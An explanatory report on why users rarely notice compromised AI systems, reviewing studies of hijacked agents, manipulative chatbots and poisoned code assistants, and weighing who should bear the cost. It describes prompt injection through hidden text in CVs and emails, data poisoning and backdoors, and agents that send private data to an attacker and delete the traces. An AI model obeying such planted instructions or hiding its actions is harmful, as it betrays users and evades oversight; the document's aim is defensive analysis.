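# Why users find it hard to tell that an AI system has been compromised, and who should be responsible for protecting them

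## What a compromised AI system is, and what its user can see

An AI system is a model plus its instructions, its memory, the tools and data sources it draws on, and the software that runs it. ChatGPT and the assistant in a programmer's code editor are both examples. A compromise is an unauthorised change to any part of the system, or to what it reads, that makes it serve someone else's purposes. Users usually get no notice of the change. The system keeps its name, web address and writing style, and most of its answers may stay as good as before.

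In 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a guide to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. The agencies compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, because an attacker can use the agent's legitimate access to copy out data or disable defences while it appears "to function normally". If the user cannot see the change, someone else may have to look for it, and the law has to settle who pays for the damage if nobody finds it in time.

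### The parts that someone can alter

An AI system can be thought of as a stack of layers, and different people have access to different layers. Two kinds of organisation control most of the stack. The provider develops the system or its model and puts it on the market. The deployer uses it in its own work or service, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website.

| Layer | What it is | Who can alter it, and how |
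|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds | An outsider plants corrupted examples where the developer gathers training data, or an insider with access to the files retrains the model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions from the provider or deployer, which the user usually cannot see | An employee, or an attacker with an employee's login, edits the text |
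| Retrieved content | Web pages, emails and documents that the system reads as it works | Anyone who can publish a page or send an email hides instructions in it |
| Memory | What an assistant stores between conversations | An outsider whose text the system reads gets it to store a false or biased entry |
| Tools | Programs the model can call, such as a search engine or a payment service | The tool's maker, or someone with a lookalike tool under a similar name, changes the code or the description that the model relies on when it picks a tool |
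| Software packages | Ready-made components that the system's builders install | A maintainer, or a thief with the maintainer's password, slips hostile code into an update |
| Server | The computers on which all of this runs | An intruder, or an administrator at the hosting company, swaps the model or rewrites the answers on their way out |

Attacks on the weights take the most preparation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide for organisations that use AI describes data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the model learns wrong patterns. Poisoning can happen during the original training or during fine-tuning, a later, smaller round of training that adapts the model to a purpose. It can also leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input.

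Attacks through retrieved content need the least access, and they work because of how language models process text. For example, a recruitment system might instruct a model to score each CV against the job requirements. If a candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, the model may obey it. Security people call this attack prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses this example and compares the weakness with one in databases, where attackers once typed commands into ordinary form fields. Engineers fixed that problem by making the database treat anything entered in a field as data and never as a command. A language model has no such division, because it receives the employer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts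 the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness.

*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), written by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, classes a weakness as an AI weakness if it exists only because there is a machine-learning model, and as a software weakness if it would exist anyway. By that rule, the lower layers, such as packages and servers, mostly have ordinary software weaknesses, which firms have decades of practice in defending against. That practice helps less when a model runs on top of them. The agencies' 2026 guide warns that compromised third-party components "can be very difficult to detect" in agents, because agents are opaque.

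### Compromise, error, misuse and authorised change

Many bad answers are not caused by an attacker, because language models also produce false statements, called hallucinations, on their own. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing at least six court cases that did not exist, which he attributed to research he had done with ChatGPT. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the episode as a case of hallucination.

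Misuse by the user is a different case. ChatGPT users found that they could get round its safety restrictions by having it play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". Security writers often class such tricks with prompt injection, since both work by feeding the model crafted text. But DAN users wanted the result and knew where it came from, so no one was working against them. The distinction is less clear inside an organisation. The agencies imagine an agent that installs software patches on a company's machines. An employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both, deleting evidence. Nobody has altered the agent, but the employee has misused it and the employer is the victim.

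Providers change their systems often and are entitled to do so. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology report lists retraining, bug fixes and updates as routine maintenance, and notes that models can degrade over time without them. An authorised change may still annoy users or leave them worse off. It differs from a compromise in that the organisation made it through its own procedures, which users cannot see.

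In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant to compare three accounting packages, and it recommends the most expensive one with a paragraph of good reasons. The assistant may have relied on an out-of-date review, or the wording of the question may have biased the answer. The provider may have updated the model last week to a version that gives more weight to features than to price. Or the vendor of the recommended package may have hidden a message to AI systems on its product page. All four causes can produce the same response, word for word.

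### Why the user cannot easily tell

A user mostly sees the output. The people who run the system can see more, but even for them the agencies call outputs "some of the few concrete data points available" for monitoring an agent. Logs can also mislead. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool attached to a procurement agent and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action under its own identity.

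Users learn little about whether an AI system has been compromised by repeating a request. Unlike a pocket calculator, a working language model can give different answers to the same question, because it normally picks its words with some randomness. The agencies point out that apparently identical prompts can also lead an agent to different actions. The text in its working memory may differ, or a web page may have changed between attempts. A different answer on the second attempt is therefore no evidence of tampering. Getting the same answer is only weak evidence that the system is sound, because a planted instruction may still be there and affect the second attempt too. Asking the assistant whether anyone has tampered with it doesn't settle the question either, since the answer comes from the same system.

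People do have habits for spotting ordinary attacks, and those habits watch for things that are missing here. A phishing email comes from an unknown sender who wants something. A hijacked laptop may run slow because hostile software is using its processor. A browser shows a certificate warning when a website cannot prove its identity. With a compromised assistant the user opened the conversation, so there is no stranger to distrust. The work runs on the provider's machines, and one added sentence in a system prompt slows nothing that a user would notice. The certificate is valid, since the connection really does reach the right company; the trouble lies further in. (Some attacks do cause slowness, by flooding a system with work until it runs out of capacity, and the agencies tell operators to treat unusual performance as a possible symptom. From the user's chair it looks like a busy afternoon.)

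The difference in mindset may matter most. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, argue that a person reading an unsolicited message acts as a gatekeeper, checking whether it is safe, whereas a person using an agent acts as a manager, checking whether the delegated job is done. Fluent, confident answers make users even less wary. When the researchers had people work with hijacked agents, only 8.6% noticed the attack.

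### What an odd answer is worth as evidence

Users sometimes notice that something seems wrong with an AI system. An observation is a sign of compromise if it is much more likely when the system is compromised than when it is not. The strength of a sign is how often it appears in compromised systems divided by how often it appears in clean ones. Something equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way, however alarming it looks.

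Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 session in 10,000 is compromised, and that odd answers appear in 50% of compromised sessions and 5% of clean ones. The ratio is 10, which sounds strong. Now count a million sessions:

- 100 are compromised, and 50 of those contain an odd answer.
- 999,900 are clean, and 49,995 of those contain an odd answer.
- So 50,045 sessions contain an odd answer, and 50 of them are compromised.

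The chance that a session with an odd answer is compromised is 50 divided by 50,045, or about 0.1%. That is ten times the original 0.01%, but a user who concludes that someone has tampered with the system will still be raising a false alarm 999 times in 1,000. A normal answer lowers the chance only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 19,000, because half of the compromised sessions show nothing odd.

The odds that a system is compromised after a user sees a sign of it equal the odds before, multiplied by the sign's likelihood ratio. Here, a ratio of 10 changes odds of 1 to 9,999 into 10 to 9,999. The sign would need a ratio of about 10,000 to bring the user to an even chance. The ratios for two strange answers cannot simply be multiplied to get 100, because one confusing question can produce several bad replies in a row.

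The result depends heavily on the first number, the share of sessions that are compromised. If that share were 1 in 100, as it might be for someone whose assistant reads strangers' documents all day, the same odd answer would mean a 9% chance of compromise, and a few minutes of checking would be worthwhile. The 50% could also change, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden will try to make compromised sessions look ordinary. If odd answers became as rare in compromised sessions as in clean ones, the ratio would fall to 1.

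Stronger signs of compromise tend to be where users cannot see them. For example, a change to the system prompt that no one at the company approved is very strong evidence of compromise, because it hardly ever happens in a clean system, and the company can check for it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and to compare its behaviour with an established baseline. Individual users have neither the logs nor the baseline to do this.

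### Who could prevent the harm, find it, or pay for it

The attacker is the first to blame, but that doesn't help a victim who cannot identify or reach them. That leaves the user, the provider, the deployer, and the government that makes rules for the other three. (One company can be both provider and deployer, as when it sells an assistant built on its own model.) Their responsibility covers three tasks, and there is no reason one party should do them all: prevention (making a compromise harder or limiting what it can do), detection (noticing a compromise and stopping it), and compensation (repaying victims for their losses).

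One long-standing way to assign the tasks comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who began in 1961 to analyse accident law by its effect on behaviour. Posner (2005) recalls in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that, until then, the only economic question people asked about accidents was how best to compensate the victims. Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that liability also changes what people do beforehand. In his 1970 book, Calabresi took the main purpose of accident law to be reducing the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. It follows that the law should place the loss on the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", now more commonly called the least-cost avoider.

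Suppose each of the 100 compromised sessions in the invented example costs its user £500, for a total of £50,000 if nobody does anything. If users investigate every odd answer, at five minutes each and £20 an hour, they spend about £83,000 on 50,045 checks. If every check succeeds, this prevents £25,000 of harm. With the remaining £25,000 of harm, the total cost is £108,000, which is worse than doing nothing. If the provider could stop 80 of the 100 compromises with a fix that costs £10,000, the total would be £20,000, and the provider would be the least-cost avoider. If the fix cost £100,000, it would be cheaper on these figures to let the harm happen and argue about compensation.

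Nobody has the true figures for who could avoid the harm most cheaply. For such cases, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) proposes that the cost should fall on the party that can most easily bargain with whoever the cheapest avoider turns out to be. For AI systems, that points towards the provider or the deployer, who already have contracts with suppliers and customers, whereas a million users cannot easily negotiate together. This is only a presumption, and the same contracts let a provider push the cost back onto people who could not have avoided the harm.

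Users cannot take some precautions themselves because only the builder can add them to the product. For example, David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between two developers that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power over the user's files than the stranger has.

Least-cost avoidance fits less well when a precaution needs two parties at once. A confirmation box before an agent sends money, for example, is useless unless the provider builds it and the user reads it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, restrict the idea to cases where care by one party makes care by the other unnecessary. Even in those cases, they find that both parties may take too little care. Neither may know what precautions would cost the other, so neither can predict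 whom a court will blame, and each one's care lowers the other's risk of liability as well as its own. They propose fining anyone who breaks a safety rule, whether or not harm follows, which gives each party its own reason to comply. This is an argument for a government role in prevention, though they acknowledge assuming an ideal regulator that industry has not captured.

Compensation needs its own justification. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, set out the three kinds of cost that Calabresi wanted to minimise: primary costs, which are injuries and the effort of avoiding them; secondary costs, which arise when losses fall on people who cannot spread them; and tertiary costs, which are the costs of running the legal system. Preventing and detecting compromises reduces primary costs, and compensating victims reduces secondary costs. Posner objects that a payment from an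 injurer or insurer to a victim is a transfer, not a cost. He also objects, more broadly, that Calabresi condemned negligence liability without studying how it worked in practice. The same caution applies to AI, because which party can stop a given compromise most cheaply is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one layer to the next. Efficiency does not have to be the only consideration. Calabresi and Melamed let a society also weigh the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice, so a legislature could decide that someone who had no way to see the harm should not bear it, even where shifting the loss saves no money.

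## An experiment with 303 people and hijacked AI agents

The finding that only 8.6% noticed a hijacked agent comes from an experiment that Li and colleagues published in February 2026. They built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where volunteers did everyday and office tasks with working AI agents, and they planted an attack in every task. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each participant got a separate copy, so nothing could leak between sessions. The platform logged the conversation, the participant's clicks and the agent's internal steps, so the researchers could see exactly what an agent had done, but the participant could not.

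Before recruiting participants, Li and colleagues ran each attack ten times on each of six models. On GPT-4o the attacks worked in 98.9% of runs, so almost everyone who later reported nothing unusual had been working with a misbehaving agent.

### The nine tasks

Li and colleagues sort their attacks by the part of the agent they corrupt: the information it takes in, its memory, or its use of tools.

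| The participant's task | What the researchers corrupted | What the agent did as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters for advertised jobs | Information: invisible text on the web page with the advertisement | Used the German spelling "Universität" in an English letter |
| Choose the best job applicant | Information: an invisible layer in one applicant's CV | Ranked that applicant too high |
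| Write a medical report from a depression questionnaire | Information: hidden text in the completed form | Reported a dangerously high score for someone who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a job candidate's code | Information: a comment inside the code | Misjudged the code's quality and security |
| Answer a difficult question with sources | Information: the page at the top of the search results | Stopped searching and made up its citations |
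| Find a software package for a new function | Memory: a false guide among the documents the agent consults | Recommended a malicious package with a lookalike name |
| Book a health appointment, then a flight | Memory: poor separation between the two bookings | Put the user's heart surgery into the flight booking |
| Review and answer emails | Memory: an instruction inside an incoming email | Sent private details to the attacker and deleted the traces |
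| Compare ways to travel | Tools: the written description of one ride service | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

The flight booking task differs from the others because nobody attacks the agent. The agent carries information from one job into the next, which is a design fault rather than a compromise. The email attack could also go under information, since it arrives in a message that the agent reads.

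### Two tasks from start to finish

In the hiring task, the participant plays someone who has to pick the most qualified candidate. The participant gives the agent the CVs, which are ordinary-looking PDF files, and the agent recommends a candidate and gives its reasons.

One of the files has a layer of text that a PDF viewer doesn't display but that software reads. This hidden text contains instructions to credit the applicant with strengths the CV doesn't support, such as a superior education, and it targets a keyword in the job description, experience in mathematics. The agent follows the instructions and gives the participant a well-argued case for the wrong person. The CV looks normal when opened, so the participant could only notice the problem by comparing the agent's reasons with the visible text, which means doing the reading that the agent was supposed to do for them. The agent's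 builder could check more easily by comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text that a person sees on the page.

The email task leaves participants even less evidence of the attack. The participant opens a simulated inbox and asks the agent to go through the messages and reply. When the agent reads a message from the attacker, it collects personal information from the other emails, sends it to the attacker in a reply, and then deletes both the attacker's message and that reply. It also sends the replies the participant asked for. A participant who had read every message before handing over the inbox might have spotted the attacker's instruction. Afterwards, the evidence is in the platform's logs, which participants don't see.

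With the weakest of the study's warnings in place, participants noticed something in the email task 9.3% of the time.

### Who took part, and what counted as noticing

Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and offered €9 an hour. Participants had to be adults, fluent in English and working on a desktop or laptop. The researchers excluded 26 of the 329 people who finished because nine had rushed, seven had not followed the instructions, and ten had given nonsensical or copied answers. Of the remaining 303, just over half used AI language models every day, 89% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 119 worked in IT or other technical jobs.

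Each participant did a set of three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes, since all nine would have taken more than two hours. The introduction encouraged them to concentrate on the work and did not mention planted attacks. Afterwards they answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Anyone who answered "Yes" or "Unsure" counted as having perceived a risk. To count as having correctly identified the attack, a participant also had to describe how it worked.

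The standard for perceiving a risk is thus low. A participant who disliked a clumsy sentence and ticked "Unsure" would meet it. The sample questionnaire for the cover-letter task could also inflate the figures. Participants describe what they noticed, and two questions later they read that one letter contained manipulated content. Anyone who filled in the three questionnaires one after another therefore knew about planted attacks before answering the second.

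### Three levels of warning

Every participant got one of three warnings. The static disclaimer was a single notice at the start, like a cookie banner. The persistent reminder was a small icon and caution beside every reply. The interrupting alert was a dialog that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and the participant had to acknowledge it before continuing.

| Warning | People assigned, in the description of the method | People, in the results | Perceived a risk |
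|---|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | 101 | 183 | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 103 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% |

Correct identification was rarer. Under the static disclaimer it was 2.7%, and with the interrupting alert it seems to have reached 17.2%. (Li and colleagues call both numbers perception rates in one passage, but in their conclusion the 2.7% is the share who correctly identified the attack.)

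The paper describes 8.6% as a share of participants, but the figure only works as a share of tasks. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 47 of the 549 tasks they did does. The other percentages in the table of warnings also fit as shares of tasks. The result is slightly less bleak when counted by person, since 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, perceived an attack at some point in the study.

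The two columns of group sizes are harder to reconcile. Both add up to 303, so the difference does not come from dropping people. The results count people rather than tasks, since there were 909 tasks and the 119 technical professionals listed in the results match the number in the sample. Li and colleagues describe random assignment into three balanced groups, but random assignment would practically never put 183 of 303 people into one of them.

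The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, which affects how much of the difference between groups can be attributed to the warnings. They may have moved people who never saw their reminder or alert into the static group before analysing the data, though this is a guess. If so, the people left in the other two groups would be the more attentive ones, and the warnings would look more effective than they are. If the groups in the results really were random, the jump from 8.6% to 20% or 25% is too large to be due to chance. The gap between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance, since it is 36 tasks against 45 out of 180 each.

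### Why so many people missed the attacks

Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt sure that they could spot problems with AI, and 75.9% said that they often checked its output. Li and colleagues call this an illusion of preparedness and count overconfidence among the reasons why people are susceptible. Their figures only partly support this. People with high confidence noticed something in 8.04% of tasks and people with lower confidence in 8.89%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence didn't predict who would notice, but it doesn't seem to have made anybody worse at noticing. The survey had also asked about errors and unexpected behaviour in general, and someone may be quite good at catching a wrong date but have no chance of spotting an invisible layer in a PDF.

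Li and colleagues' main explanation is that people concentrate on getting the work done and have no attention left for security. Only 24% noticed the static disclaimer, and one IT professional said, "I didn't notice any risk alerts as I was more focused on solving problems." Other participants said they checked the agent's first few results and trusted it from then on, or relaxed after a run of good answers.

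These remarks are believable, but the experiment didn't test them. Li and colleagues didn't vary how absorbing each task was, so they can't say how much absorption contributed. People did notice more often when an alert interrupted them, as one would expect if absorption were the problem. But the alert also told them to be suspicious, which could have had the same effect on people who were already paying full attention.

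A competing explanation is that there was often little to see. The results for individual tasks give it some support:

- Cover letters: 6.3% noticed something with the static disclaimer, 40% with the alert.
- Answering a question with sources: 9.8% and 50%.
- Comparing ways to travel: 7.9% and 15%.
- Emails: 9.3% and 15%.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. Spotting a German word in an English letter or clicking on a citation that doesn't exist takes a moment, whereas checking a travel itinerary or an email's authenticity takes real work. The email result has a simpler explanation, since the agent had deleted the evidence. About 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people, and the last two rises could be chance. Making people stop and look helps when the evidence is on the screen, but when it isn't, an attentive user does about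 as badly as a distracted one.

Li and colleagues also claim, based on the medical task, that people know when a task is risky and still don't act on it. Participants rated the medical attack the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it in only 7.3% of cases. However, the sample questionnaire asks for the severity rating in the same question that reveals the manipulation. If the medical questionnaire did the same, participants were rating the attack in hindsight, so their ratings don't show that they were aware of any danger while writing the report.

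### Whether experts did worse

Li and colleagues also report what they call an expert's paradox. Technical professionals noticed less than everyone else under each warning: 6.8% against 9.6% with the static disclaimer, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the agent's output, such as the quality of its code, and take for granted how the agent produced it.

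The paper reports no significance test for this comparison. A test on its counts, with all three warnings combined, gives a p-value of roughly 0.2, so a gap this large would appear fairly often even if professionals and other people were equally good at noticing. This calculation overstates the evidence for the paradox, because it treats each person's three tasks as if three different people had done them.

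The most striking gap is in the software-package task, where none of the 22 technical professionals noticed anything and 3 of the 37 other participants (8.1%) did. If two of the professionals had noticed, their group would have had the higher rate. Li and colleagues also say they gave the coding tasks to people with a relevant background, so some of the 37 may have been experienced programmers with a different job title.

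Their evidence on education is stronger. People with a master's degree or a doctorate noticed something in 4.64% of tasks, compared with 10.68% for people with less education. The difference (p = 0.0028) remains statistically significant after allowing for the ten factors they tested. But an advanced degree in another field doesn't make someone an expert on AI agents, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested experts in medicine, recruitment or finance.

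The paradox may not matter much for the question of responsibility. A company that relies on its technical staff to notice a compromised agent needs them to be much better at it than other people, and the study provides no evidence that they are.

### What nobody measured: false alarms

Every task that participants saw contained a planted fault, so we don't know how many of them would have reported something unusual about a sound agent. Li and colleagues ran clean versions of the tasks only to check that different models gave similar answers.

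Without that number, the 8.6% is hard to interpret. If 8% of people working with a clean agent had also answered "Yes" or "Unsure", a user's suspicion would be almost no evidence that an agent was compromised. The warnings are hard to judge for the same reason. A reminder beside every reply might make people better at telling compromised agents from clean ones, or it might just make them more suspicious of both. The rise in correct identification suggests some real improvement, since it is harder to describe an attack by luck than to tick "Unsure". But a provider can't tell from it how many users would stop trusting a clean product.

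People who missed an attack despite a reminder or an alert often said they trusted AI agents more afterwards, apparently because they took the warning as a sign of a careful system. In the alert group, those who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed it (3.96). Li and colleagues interpret the high ratings as a sign that people welcome interruptions. But a provider that chose its warnings by customer satisfaction could end up favoring those that don't help users notice attacks.

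### What a warning has to know

An alert that appears when an agent produces suspicious output requires a way to detect that output. The HAT-Lab researchers didn't need a detector because they had planted every attack themselves, and they don't describe one that would find an attack. A persistent reminder doesn't need a detector, but it is the same whether or not the agent is compromised, so it doesn't show users which is the case.

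A later study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), tried much more specific warnings. It had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful aim, such as risky financial decisions, without revealing it. Nobody had tampered with this chatbot, since its makers gave it the aim, but the user's situation is the same as when an intruder has rewritten the system prompt.

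Everyone talked to the same manipulative chatbot for seven to ten messages. A control group of 250 saw an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used DISARM, an interface that marks manipulation as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative, which also named the kind of pressure in the latest reply. From then on, any reply that used a manipulative tactic carried a tag labelling the tactic emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might work on the reader, and the hidden aim it might serve. A running summary showed how much of the conversation had been manipulative.

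Smith and colleagues asked participants to rate how true they found a statement linked to the chatbot's aim, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The control group moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position and the DISARM group 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. The shifts varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of over 20 points, but the 12-point difference between the groups was statistically significant. People with the tags also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 on a seven-point scale, against 5.0) and were less willing to act on its advice (3.2 against 4.2).

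This looks far more encouraging than HAT-Lab, although the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues asked whether people noticed an attack, while Smith and colleagues asked whether people changed their minds, after telling half of them that there was something to notice. The evidence in Smith and colleagues' study was also easier to show to users. Flattery or a false claim to authority appears in the reply, so an interface can highlight the phrase and the user can judge it immediately. No phrase in the travel agent's comparison would have looked wrong, because the agent presented the inflated fare as an ordinary price.

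Although people in the DISARM group could see the tags, the researchers found no pushback in 40.5% of the 1,927 messages they sent, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who went along with the chatbot more often also shifted further towards its position, although that may just mean that more persuadable people argued less.

Participants got the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so the researchers cannot tell which part produced the results. The study covered one sitting, and people may pay less attention to tags after seeing them for a month. As in HAT-Lab, there was no uncompromised system for comparison. The researchers cannot say whether the interface would have discouraged people from following good advice from such a system, or how people would react to incorrect tags.

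The tags were almost never wrong in this experiment because the interface took them from a plan the chatbot had to write before each reply, naming the tactic and the hidden aim it would use, if any. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model doing the same job scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against the two humans, barely better than chance. They gave up on that approach and acknowledge that a real product wouldn't have the plan to work from. An attacker who has altered a chatbot has no reason to make it declare its tactics.

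Some researchers use a second AI model to watch the first. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people who already used ChatGPT or Claude installed a browser extension that used a separate auditing model to warn them about risky replies in real time. The researchers concede that the auditor may raise false alarms and miss real problems. Participants rated how helpful the warnings were, which doesn't show whether the warnings were correct. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings. An auditor that could read the conversation but not the email or tool description that had corrupted the agent would face much the same problem as the user.

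Whoever runs the agent can see more than its user, and researchers are building detectors that search the records for signs of hijacking. Even when such a detector works, it can catch the hijacking too late. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), the detectors score the record of each session once it has finished, and an alert sends the session to an analyst. The researchers state that this identifies hijacked sessions but does not prevent the agent's actions. An alert that interrupted the agent would need the verdict while the agent was still at work. In the email task, an analyst could find out afterwards what the agent had sent and to whom, but the attacker would already have it.

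## Experiments with a chatbot and a coding assistant that gave harmful advice

In HAT-Lab's email task, the agent deleted the evidence of the attack, so even an attentive user had little to notice. Harmful advice, by contrast, appears on the screen. If a chatbot recommends a three-letter password, anyone who knows a little about passwords can reject it. Experiments with bad advice therefore show how much knowledge protects people when the problem is visible.

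### A security chatbot that changed partway through

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) had 15 people, none of them cybersecurity professionals, set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help. The researchers, from the universities of Waterloo and Guelph in Canada, said they were testing a new cybersecurity assistant. Participants had to choose a password and configure antivirus software, a firewall, disk encryption and the automatic screen lock on a simulated Windows computer that recorded their actions.

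The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the language model Llama 3.2, one to give standard advice and one to give harmful advice that contradicted standard practice. The harmful version supported its advice with invented reasons, such as the claim that modern practice no longer requires long passwords. They trained both versions to give correct directions through the Windows menus, because wrong directions had confused people in a pilot. Participants used the standard version for three tasks and the harmful version for the last two, and nothing in the chat window showed the switch. The order of the tasks varied, so for each topic, some participants got advice from the harmful version.

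Eight participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three followed none. (Lit and colleagues also count 16 of 30 tasks completed with bad advice, although eight people with two tasks and four with one would make 20. The lower figure may leave out tasks that participants considered unfinished.)

After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were from 1 to 5. The researchers counted 1 and 2 as distrust and 4 and 5 as trust, and classified the 3s by what participants had written and done.

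| Task | What the altered chatbot advised | Trusted the altered version | Trusted the sound version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Firewall | Open two ports (entry points for network traffic) | 3 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| Antivirus | Run several programs at once | 4 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
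| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest delay | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

### Which advice people believed

People were most suspicious of the advice on encryption and screen locks, topics that require little technical knowledge. Someone who has never encrypted a drive can still see why a company would want to protect its customers' details and why an unlocked laptop is a risk.

The advice to run more than one antivirus program was also wrong, because the programs can interfere with each other. But it came with a reason that sounded right, which was that one program might catch malware another had missed. One participant called the advice "a smart move". The people who doubted it did so because of something they already knew or believed, such as the rule that a computer should have only one antivirus program.

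Passwords are the exception to this pattern. Lit and colleagues had expected the password advice to be among the easiest to recognize as bad, but participants were split. One ignored it, while others chose short passwords or names. The researchers suggest that participants took the advice for one more set of password rules, because people are used to rules that differ between websites.

Participants also judged the chatbot by what they could check, mostly whether a button was where the chatbot said it was. One person rejected the advice to disable the screen lock but trusted the chatbot slightly more than before, apparently because its directions to the setting were accurate. Another lost all trust in the firewall instructions after trying to follow them in the wrong program. An attacker can therefore make advice more trusted by giving accurate directions for following it.

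Doubting an answer is of limited use to people who don't have a better one. Four participants completed the task despite rating their trust very low. One of them, who knew nothing about firewalls, followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness".

The laboratory setting probably contributed to this last result. Participants couldn't look anything up online. The written tasks told them to configure the laptop "based on the advice" of the chatbot, they knew that researchers were observing them, and the laptop wasn't theirs. People at home might have searched for a second opinion or left the firewall alone. But an employee whose company provides an official chatbot is under some pressure to use it. With 15 people and five or six ratings per task for the altered version, the differences between topics are suggestive at best. The researchers also chose bad advice that contradicts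 common guidance, and an attacker could choose something subtler.

### How much their distrust was worth

Participants also used a sound chatbot, so this experiment gives a rough measure of false alarms, which HAT-Lab did not. They distrusted the altered version in 17 of 28 ratings (61%) and the sound version in 8 of 42 (19%), so distrust was about three times as likely for the altered version. If 1 session in 10,000 is compromised, as in the earlier invented example, a user's distrust raises the chance that the session is compromised to about 1 in 3,000.

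These ratios are rough because each person gave several ratings, the altered version always came last, and the researchers used people's behaviour to classify some of the ratings. But the screen-lock task shows why the ratio is so low. The unaltered chatbot made up recommendations on that topic and told some people they could leave the screen unlocked for 30 or even 45 minutes. Five of the eight people who rated it distrusted it, and they were right about the advice, although no one had tampered with the chatbot.

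No participant reported suspecting the switch, but the questionnaire did not ask about tampering, so some may have suspected it without saying so. The comments suggest that people had other explanations. When the chatbot told one participant to disable the screen lock, the participant decided that it "just tries to maximize the time". Another took the last few answers "with a grain of salt" but still concluded that the chatbot could be helpful. The participant who came closest to the truth mentioned how easily someone could seed an AI system with malicious material, but distrusted chatbots in general and had also given the uncompromised version a low rating.

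### Professional developers with a poisoned assistant

Software developers should be in a better position, since they can read the code an assistant suggests, test it and compare it with documentation. Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this early on in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, with tools that are now several generations old. They looked at a code-completion tool, which suggests the next piece of a line as the developer types, and a code-generation tool, which writes a whole passage from a description in English.

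The researchers first surveyed 238 people, most of them computer science students in the United States. Nearly all (95%) had used a code completion or code generation tool. About half said they often or always trusted completion tools, but only 12% said the same of generation tools. Of those who answered a follow-up email, 92% had never heard of attackers poisoning the training data of such tools.

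The researchers then brought in 30 professional developers from three companies. They gave ten a poisoned completion tool, ten a poisoned generation tool, and ten no assistant. They asked the developers to write code that encrypted social security numbers, looked up students in a database, and found the internet address behind a domain name. They didn't mention the poisoning. When a request contained an ordinary term that the researchers had chosen as a trigger, the model suggested code that worked but was insecure.

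The table shows how many of the finished programs had each flaw, with the share that came from the poisoned suggestion in brackets.

| Flaw | Completion tool | Generation tool | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key written into the program, where anyone with the code can read it | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) | 44% |
| A weak method of encryption | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) | 11% |
| A database query that an outsider can hijack | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) | 90% |
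| A system command that an outsider can hijack | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) | 20% |

Developers accepted the insecure suggestion in 70% to 90% of cases with the generation tool and in 30% to 40% with the completion tool, even though survey respondents trusted generation tools far less. The survey and the experiment involved different people, but as with the security chatbot, people may distrust a tool and still do what it suggests.

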